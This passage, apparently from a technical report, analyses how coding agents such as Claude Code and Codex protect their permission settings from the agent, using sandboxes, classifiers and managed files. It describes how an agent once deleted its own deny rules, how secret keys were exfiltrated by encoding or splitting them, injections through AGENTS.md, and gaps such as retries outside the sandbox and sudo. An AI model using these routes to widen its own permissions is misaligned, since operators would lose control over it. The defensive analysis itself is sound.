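Users who want their agent to configure itself would lose little. The agent can still write the rule and explain the options, and only the final decision moves to the operator. One workflow ZTAC completed was changing editor settings with a reviewer's approval. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6 per cent of policy updates expanded the agent's permissions, so a person would have had to approve few of them. Coding may need more expansions than AgentDojo's office tasks, because it is harder to predict which commands a repair will require.

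Some users will want to skip even that decision, for example when an agent works overnight. They can write broader rules before it starts. The agent will then have more freedom, but it won't be able to expand its own permissions while nobody is watching.

Separate accounts are harder to use on a laptop. If the agent has its own account, the developer may be unable to edit files it creates, and the agent may not find the developer's tools, passwords or installed libraries. Each problem has a solution, but few people will work through them all for a small bug fix.

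A sandbox avoids most of this because it can limit one program and everything that program starts without giving them a new account. ZTAC works this way on macOS. It added about 4 milliseconds to a simple request, too little to notice, and increased the run time of a short Python program from 8 milliseconds to 26.

ZTAC's main drawback is that it blocks ordinary work. To keep control of every program, it prevents the programs it starts from starting others. This broke a build that runs several programs and the creation of a Python virtual environment, a private set of libraries for one project. A developer who meets such failures every day will probably turn the protection off.

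Protecting only the rules file is much easier than protecting everything ZTAC covers. If the file is outside the workspace, a sandbox can leave its folder off the list of places the agent may write. Settings inside the project are harder to protect, especially on Linux. According to Commey, Linux's Landlock sandbox grants access to whole folders and can't exclude particular files inside them. Commey suggests giving programs a view of the workspace without the protected files, but has not built a Linux version. Vendors could reasonably protect the rules file first and improve protection for the rest later.

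The hardest objection is that people approve prompts by habit. An operator who accepts everything will still approve bad changes in a trusted window, and those changes will then count as authorized. ZTAC produced 8 prompts in 46 operations, and a simulated reviewer approved them all. Commey did not study how tired or accurate a real reviewer would be. Progent's perfect result with human review does little to answer the objection, because a person checking policies in an experiment has more reason to pay attention than a developer during a working day.

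Separating rule changes from single commands lets rule changes have their own kind of prompt, which is easier to recognise. If most tasks need no rule change, operators will see this prompt rarely enough to notice it. The decision process could also make refusal the default. Alternatively, it could use Saltzer and Schroeder's prescripts to delay a dangerous change or require approval from a second person, since asking the same tired person twice would be no substitute.

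These measures ensure that the operator makes a decision and sees an accurate account of what it will change, though the decision may still be a bad one.

### What separation would not stop

An agent can still do anything harmful that its rules allow. The two attacks that succeeded against ZTAC sent a secret key to a website the policy permitted. One encoded the key, and the other split it across two messages, so a scan for passwords and keys didn't recognise it. The agent already had permission to read the key and contact the site. To prevent this, the operator would have to deny the agent access to either the key or the site, or the harness would have to track where secret data goes.

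The three injected actions that got past CapScope were also within the rules. Bouras and colleagues explain that an agent may get broader permissions than its job needs. Injected text can also influence how the coordinating agent describes a job, so that another agent gets the permission the attacker wanted. All three injections came from the instruction file `AGENTS.md`.

Separation doesn't make source code safe either. If a developer runs a harmful test in an ordinary terminal, the test still has the developer's full rights, and Commey says only review of the change can deal with this. Where an operator's account can change the rules without a password, such a test could change them too. Keeping the rules under a separate account or requiring a password would prevent the test from changing them, but not from doing other damage.

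Listing every file that other programs act on also remains difficult. ZTAC's default policy has 26 rules for passwords, keys, editor settings, agent hooks and similar files, and Commey expects the list to need maintenance.

Preventing an agent from editing its permission settings preserves bad rules as well as good ones, so it adds little protection when the operator has already allowed every shell command.

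## How far do current coding agents keep the two apart?

Claude Code and Codex now treat their own settings files differently from the rest of a project. Codex relies mainly on its sandbox, which is on by default and keeps the project's settings folder read-only. Claude Code relies mainly on a check in the harness. In its default mode, a second model approves or blocks the agent's changes to settings files.

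### Four kinds of protection

Vendors protect settings files in four ways, each of which depends on something different.

| Protection | Who or what stops a bad change | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt on named paths | The operator | A complete list, a harness that recognises the write, and an operator who reads the prompt |
| A model's judgement | A second model | What that model sees of the session and how it interprets it |
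| An operating-system limit on a process | The operating system | The limit being on and covering the process that writes |
| A file the agent's account can't write | The operating system | The agent having no administrator rights, and the harness giving that file priority |

VS Code uses the first kind when it asks for confirmation before Copilot's agent edits a sensitive file. The harness has to detect that a tool call will change such a file. This is easy for an edit tool, because the call contains the path, but a shell command can start a script that opens files by itself. Claude Code catches some writes made through shell commands. According to Anthropic, if a command redirects its output to a file, the harness checks that file against the protected paths even when an allow rule covers the command. Several products have also had gaps in their lists of protected names.

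Unlike a list, a model can take the operator's request into account, but it can also misread the request or give different answers in similar cases. Anthropic describes Claude Code's classifier as a control on each action, not an isolation boundary.

A sandbox limits what a running process can do, regardless of how harmless the command looked or why the model chose it. It does not protect against processes outside the sandbox.

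The fourth kind uses file ownership. According to Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)*, users can't override managed settings because only an administrator can write to the folder that holds them. This protection also depends on the harness giving that file priority over the others. In an example from OpenAI, a system-wide Codex file and the operator's personal file each add a folder to the same permission profile, and the profile then covers both folders. An agent without administrator rights couldn't rewrite the system file, but a change to the personal file would still widen the profile.

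### Claude Code and Codex side by side

The products' documentation changes often, so the table gives its dates.

| Question | Claude Code, September to November 2026 | Codex, March to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can project files loosen the rules? | Partly. Their allow rules apply once the operator trusts the folder, but they can't select auto or bypass mode | Yes, once the operator trusts the project, within any limits an administrator has set |
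| Do writes to settings get special treatment? | Yes, depending on the permission mode | Yes, the project's `.codex` folder is read-only |
| Does the operating system enforce this? | Only for shell commands, and only with the sandbox on | Yes, in the default sandbox mode |
| Is there a managed tier? | Yes | Yes |
| What happens in the most permissive mode? | The agent can edit its settings without a prompt, though deny and ask rules still apply | The agent can reach the whole machine and the network |

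The third question matters most for an operator who never changes the defaults. By default, Codex has a limit enforced by the operating system, while Claude Code relies on a model's judgement without a sandbox as a backup.

According to OpenAI, Codex also checks at startup whether the folder is under version control. If so, it recommends a mode in which the agent can write to the workspace. Otherwise it recommends read-only mode, probably because the operator couldn't easily undo a bad edit. Depending on the setup, Codex may also stay read-only until the operator trusts the folder.

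### What project files can still loosen

Claude Code ignores a project file that selects bypass mode and starts the session in the safer Manual mode. It also ignores a project file that selects auto mode, but Anthropic says it then uses the built-in default instead of the mode in the operator's own settings. That default is now auto mode for interactive terminal sessions, so this restriction is weaker than it was when the default was Manual.

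Both restrictions cover the local project file as well as the shared one. This is sensible, because the local file's contents may come from the operator, the harness or an agent.

Project files can still set the other modes, including the one that accepts file edits without a prompt, and this setting overrides the operator's personal one. Project files don't affect which mode is used in sessions started from Claude Code's VS Code extension.

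The sandbox settings follow a similar pattern. Anthropic says a project file can't turn off the sandbox's limits on files, but it can name commands to run outside the sandbox. Those commands still go through the normal permission check. Managed settings or a startup option can require a stricter form of the sandbox, in which a project file can't exempt commands this way. Before version 2.1.285, a project file could also override an operator's ban on commands leaving the sandbox after a failure.

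Restrictions are easier to add than to remove. An operator can list password files that sandboxed commands may not read. Claude Code combines these lists from all the settings files it loads, so a file can add entries but can't cancel those in another file. This resembles the rule that Fei and colleagues derived for harnesses that record authors, except that here the file containing an entry indicates who wrote it. That indication is reliable only if the agent can't write to the operator's file.

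### A different rule for each mode

Claude Code handles writes to its protected paths according to the permission mode. The table follows the rules Anthropic published in September 2026.

| Permission mode | What happens when the agent tries to write to a protected path |
|---|---|
| Manual, and the mode that accepts edits | The harness prompts the operator |
| Plan, in which the agent prepares changes without making them | The classifier decides if auto mode is available. Otherwise the harness prompts the operator |
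| Auto | The classifier decides |
| Don't ask, meant for automated runs | The harness refuses |
| Bypass | The write goes ahead |

As an exception, the write also goes ahead in plan mode if the operator has made bypass mode available in that session.

The harness makes this check before it applies allow rules, so an operator who writes a rule allowing all edits to `.claude` still gets the prompt in Manual mode. This prevents a broad allow rule for files from accidentally covering the permission rules too. In September, a single option allowed such edits in all `.claude` folders for the rest of the session. By November, the project's folder and the one in the home folder had separate options.

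If these rules had applied to Bosch's session, Claude Code in Manual mode would have prompted him before deleting his two deny rules. He would have seen the proposed edit and could have refused it, whatever his chat message meant.

The published list of protected paths also grew between September and November. Anthropic added files that the operator names at startup, the stored copy of an organisation's managed settings, and the target file when a settings file is a link. It also added the folder where Claude Code saves "mods" that the agent writes for the user.

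A mod is a plugin that runs its own code inside Claude Code. Some mods can approve tool calls. Anthropic says that on a machine with no managed settings or company login, such a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. Writing a mod can therefore have the same effect as deleting the rule, so the mods folder belongs on the list under the test used earlier for permission settings.

The agent can still edit some files inside `.claude`, such as its plans for the current session and the notes it keeps between sessions, because it needs them for its work. Like instruction files, those notes can only influence what the model proposes.

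### When a model guards the settings

Auto mode was at first the default on only some subscription plans, but it is now the default for interactive sessions on all of them. Many operators will therefore have a model deciding about protected paths without ever having chosen that. Claude Code shows a notice the first time it starts a session in auto mode by default, and operators who had already chosen another mode in their personal settings normally keep it.

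The classifier blocks actions that go beyond what the user asked for or that seem to come from hostile text. Anthropic publishes a long list of actions the classifier blocks by default, including starting another agent without human approval or a sandbox, and changing the stored record of a session. The list doesn't specifically include edits to settings files, so whether the classifier blocks them depends on how it applies its more general instructions.

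One entry on the list resembles the Windows 7 dispute. The operator changes modes with a key press or a menu, and Anthropic noted in September that asking Claude in chat to change the mode doesn't work. An agent might still try to send keystrokes to its own interface. The classifier blocks this by default and treats it as the agent changing its own permissions or oversight. Claude Code's auto mode relies on a model to recognise each attempt, whereas Microsoft made that unnecessary in Windows by running the settings panel at a higher integrity level.

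The classifier also considers what the operator says in chat. If the operator writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the operator lifts the restriction, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. But the restriction exists only in the conversation, so it can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

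To approve an action in chat, the operator must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action. Bosch offered "full permission" without saying which rules he meant, so his message would probably fail this standard. But a model applies the standard, and it could interpret an ambiguous sentence the same way the agent did.

If the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to prompting the operator. This prevents an agent from getting stuck on a mistaken refusal, but it also lets an agent that keeps trying take the question to a person who may be tired of prompts. In automated runs with nobody to prompt, the blocked action doesn't run.

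Codex also refuses a request if its reviewer agent doesn't answer in time, according to Vaughan, and the reviewer looks for attempts to send out data, search for passwords or destroy files. It handles requests that would otherwise go to the operator, such as requests to go beyond the sandbox. Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, is often the only check on an edit to the settings, because the edit tools run outside Claude Code's sandbox even when it is on.

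### What the sandboxes cover

When an operator turns on Claude Code's sandbox, shell commands can write to the project but not to the files from which Claude Code loads its settings and code, including the settings files, the MCP configuration and the folders for hooks. In the project folder, the sandbox also blocks writes to shell start-up files, editor settings and git hooks. Anthropic's reason is that a command able to edit these files could grant itself permissions or add a program that Claude Code would then run outside the sandbox.

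The limits apply to every program a sandboxed command starts, so code run by an approved test command cannot rewrite the rules. Adding an allow rule or listing a folder as writable does not lift this protection. An operator can remove it only by turning off all the sandbox's limits on files.

On Linux, the sandbox also covers settings files that don't exist yet, a case Cursor's check missed in 2025. While a command runs, the sandbox puts an empty read-only file where the settings file would go, then removes it afterwards. If the session ends abruptly, the empty file can stay behind and prevent Claude Code from saving the operator's next "always allow" answer. The protection can also make git fail when a merge needs to replace a protected file. These problems are small, but they show why a vendor might hesitate to turn the sandbox on for everyone.

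The sandbox has several limits:

- It doesn't run on native Windows.
- If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the operator has told it to stop instead.
- The agent may retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In Manual mode this needs the operator's approval, but an allow rule for the command approves the retry too.

An operator who saved an approval for `npm test` may also have approved retrying the tests without a sandbox. Strict sandbox mode turns off these retries.

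MCP servers and hooks also run outside Claude Code's sandbox. OpenAI says that Codex always requires approval for a call to an MCP tool if the tool's own description marks it as destructive. That safeguard depends on the description being accurate.

In a typical Codex session, the sandbox blocks writes to both the project's settings and the operator's personal ones, so neither needs a prompt of its own. This is closer to the first of the five separations described earlier, which puts the rules where nothing the agent runs can write. The operator can still approve a command that goes beyond the sandbox, and whether the settings stay protected then depends on that decision.

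### Managed settings in practice

Anthropic offers different ways to deliver managed settings, and a file on each machine is the simplest example of the fourth kind of protection. Atlan, a software company, tells customers who deploy its Claude Code plugin to make an administrator the file's owner and give ordinary users read-only access. An agent running under a developer's account then can't change the file in any permission mode.

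This fails if the agent can obtain administrator rights. Many developers have those rights on their own laptops, and some have set up `sudo` to work without a password, so a shell command from the agent could use it too.

Claude Code keeps a copy of the settings from Anthropic's online console in the user's home folder, together with a signature, and puts both on its list of protected paths. The developer's account can normally write to that folder, so file ownership gives the copy little protection. The signature would have the same weakness as Chromium's settings tags if programs on the machine could obtain its key. Claude Code also accepts some settings only from device management or a system file, according to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*.

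Managed settings take priority, except in a few cases where Anthropic lets a stricter value from a lower level count. But they don't fix the whole policy by themselves, because Claude Code combines most lists across levels, including lists other than permission rules. For example, a developer can add a folder that sandboxed commands may read, unless the administrator has also locked that list. An agent that managed to edit the developer's settings file could add the same folder.

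Administrators must therefore decide on each list separately. Making managed settings the only source of permission rules is the strongest of these restrictions, but it also removes much of the convenience of saved approvals. For a small company with one rule to protect its production servers, a managed deny rule is probably enough, because no allow rule elsewhere can override it.

Codex's equivalent is the requirements file. OpenAI published an example from its own use that permits only the read-only and workspace-write sandbox modes, so a developer there can't select full access, even by editing their personal settings.

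A developer who works alone can also use a managed file if they have administrator rights on the machine. They need those rights for every change, which is inconvenient for rules that change weekly but acceptable for a permanent ban on pushing to the main branch.

### The most permissive modes

The operator has to make Claude Code's bypass mode available when the session starts and accept a warning the first time. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in this mode with root privileges unless it detects that it is already in a sandbox. Deny and ask rules still apply in this mode, but the agent can edit them if they are in an ordinary settings file. In the earlier notation, U(P) now includes editing that file, so E(P) can include actions the operator has denied. The agent can't edit a deny rule in an administrator's file unless it has administrator rights.

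Operators can also turn on a setting that blocks writes outside the working folders. Anthropic says the built-in edit tools then cannot change settings files in any permission mode, including bypass. This limit applies only to the edit tools, so an operator who wants the same limit for shell commands must also use the sandbox and turn off retries outside it.

Codex has separate settings for what the agent can reach and when it must ask. *Codex CLI Approval Framework* (Vaughan, 2026) lists `danger-full-access` as the sandbox mode that gives access to the full machine and the network, and `never` as the approval policy that turns off prompts. The read-only protection for `.codex` is part of the workspace-write mode, so an operator who combines `danger-full-access` with `never` presumably lets the agent edit that folder without asking.

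Vaughan recommends giving Codex full access only inside an isolated virtual machine, much as Anthropic does for bypass mode. Isolation limits the damage the agent can do during a session, but a changed settings file can remain after the session ends. For example, Anthropic's sandbox runtime puts all of Claude Code inside a sandbox, including its edit tools and MCP servers. But Claude Code needs to write to its own configuration folder to work, so the operator has to allow those writes.

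The runtime automatically protects some sensitive files, such as git hooks and the project's MCP configuration. Anthropic tells operators to block writes to the other configuration paths, because a session inside the sandbox could otherwise leave behind a permission rule or hook that takes effect the next time the operator starts Claude Code without a sandbox. It also advises operators to review anything they left writable once an unattended run ends.
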